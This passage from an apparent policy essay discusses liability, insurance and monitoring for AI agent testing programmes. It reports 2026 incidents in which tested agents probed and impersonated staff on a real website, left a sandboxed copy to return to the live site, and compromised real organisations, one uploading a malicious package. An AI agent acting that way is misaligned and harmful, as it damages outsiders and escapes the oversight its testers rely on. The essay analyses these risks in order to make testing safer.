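In October 2026 the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They probed the site and impersonated Epoch's staff in three events, but didn't reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, adds that Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one twice.

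Other evaluations also went wrong in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The security company Irregular invented a business for agents to attack, without realising that the name matched a real web address. In a handful of runs, agents tried to break into the real site (Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*). In other tests involving Irregular, Anthropic's models compromised real organisations, and one uploaded a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems (The Record).

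The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reviewed the incidents known by August and noted that all of them happened in tests with reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions. A programme that tested agents with normal safeguards would probably cause fewer incidents per attempt, but it would make many more attempts, and its testers would be trying to make the agents misbehave.

If one attempt in a million harmed an outsider, at an average cost of $50,000 (both figures are invented), the large programme's roughly 48 million attempts a year would cause about 48 incidents and cost outsiders $2.4 million. That is more than twice what its budget allows for hosting, legal work and insurance combined. Because even rare incidents could add up to a large loss, an insurer would want to know whether the agents could reach the internet before it quoted a price.

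It may also be unclear who should pay when a test harms an outsider. The tester writes the task and runs the agent, the developer made the model, and a client may have chosen the conditions. A safe harbour doesn't help, because a developer can't authorise testing on someone else's website. The programme could agree in advance to compensate outsiders itself and then recover the money from a developer or contractor at fault. The victim would then deal with one organisation and wouldn't have to prove which of three companies caused the damage.

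Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators, which Neely summarises as informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Monitoring would be especially hard for a continuous programme. Trajectory disclosed that its oversight had a gap when a manager went on medical leave. A continuous programme would need cover for every absence, and software that automatically stops an agent when it tries to contact anything outside the test.

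Neely points out that no regulator made either organisation publish its account, and suggests that insurers could set safety standards for AI before governments do, as they did for ships and electrical devices. Insurers could do this quickly for testing programmes by refusing to cover any that didn't meet Epoch's standards.

### Contained copies and live agents

The safest test uses a contained copy of the agent, with a fake inbox, a fake bank and no connection to the outside world. Telling the agent to stay inside the test is not enough, and neither is giving it a copy of a website while it can still reach the real one.

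But testing a contained copy can produce the wrong score. The copy may lack filters that protect real customers. In Anthropic's browser test, such protections stopped nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The copy's simulated tools may also be simpler than the real ones. And the agent may notice that its surroundings are fake, as the agents in Trajectory's test did, and behave better or worse than it would for a customer.

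Testing only live agents would be worse, and few deployers would agree to it. A hijacked agent could email a real supplier or pay a real stranger, and a busy contest would create thousands of chances for that.

A sensible programme would run nearly all its attacks on contained copies and use a few live tests to check that the copies were accurate. For the live tests, it could open its own email and bank accounts, keep only a few dollars in the bank, and block payments and messages to anyone outside the programme. Strangers would be at little risk, although the email provider and the bank would still have to agree.

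Suppose the programme tries the same 300 attacks on both versions of the email agent, and 30 succeed against the copy and 60 against the live agent. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 such comparisons, so the copy is probably missing something. At 15 cents an attempt, the check costs $90. The developer would then have to find the difference and correct the copy, and the programme should publish both scores until the developer has done so.
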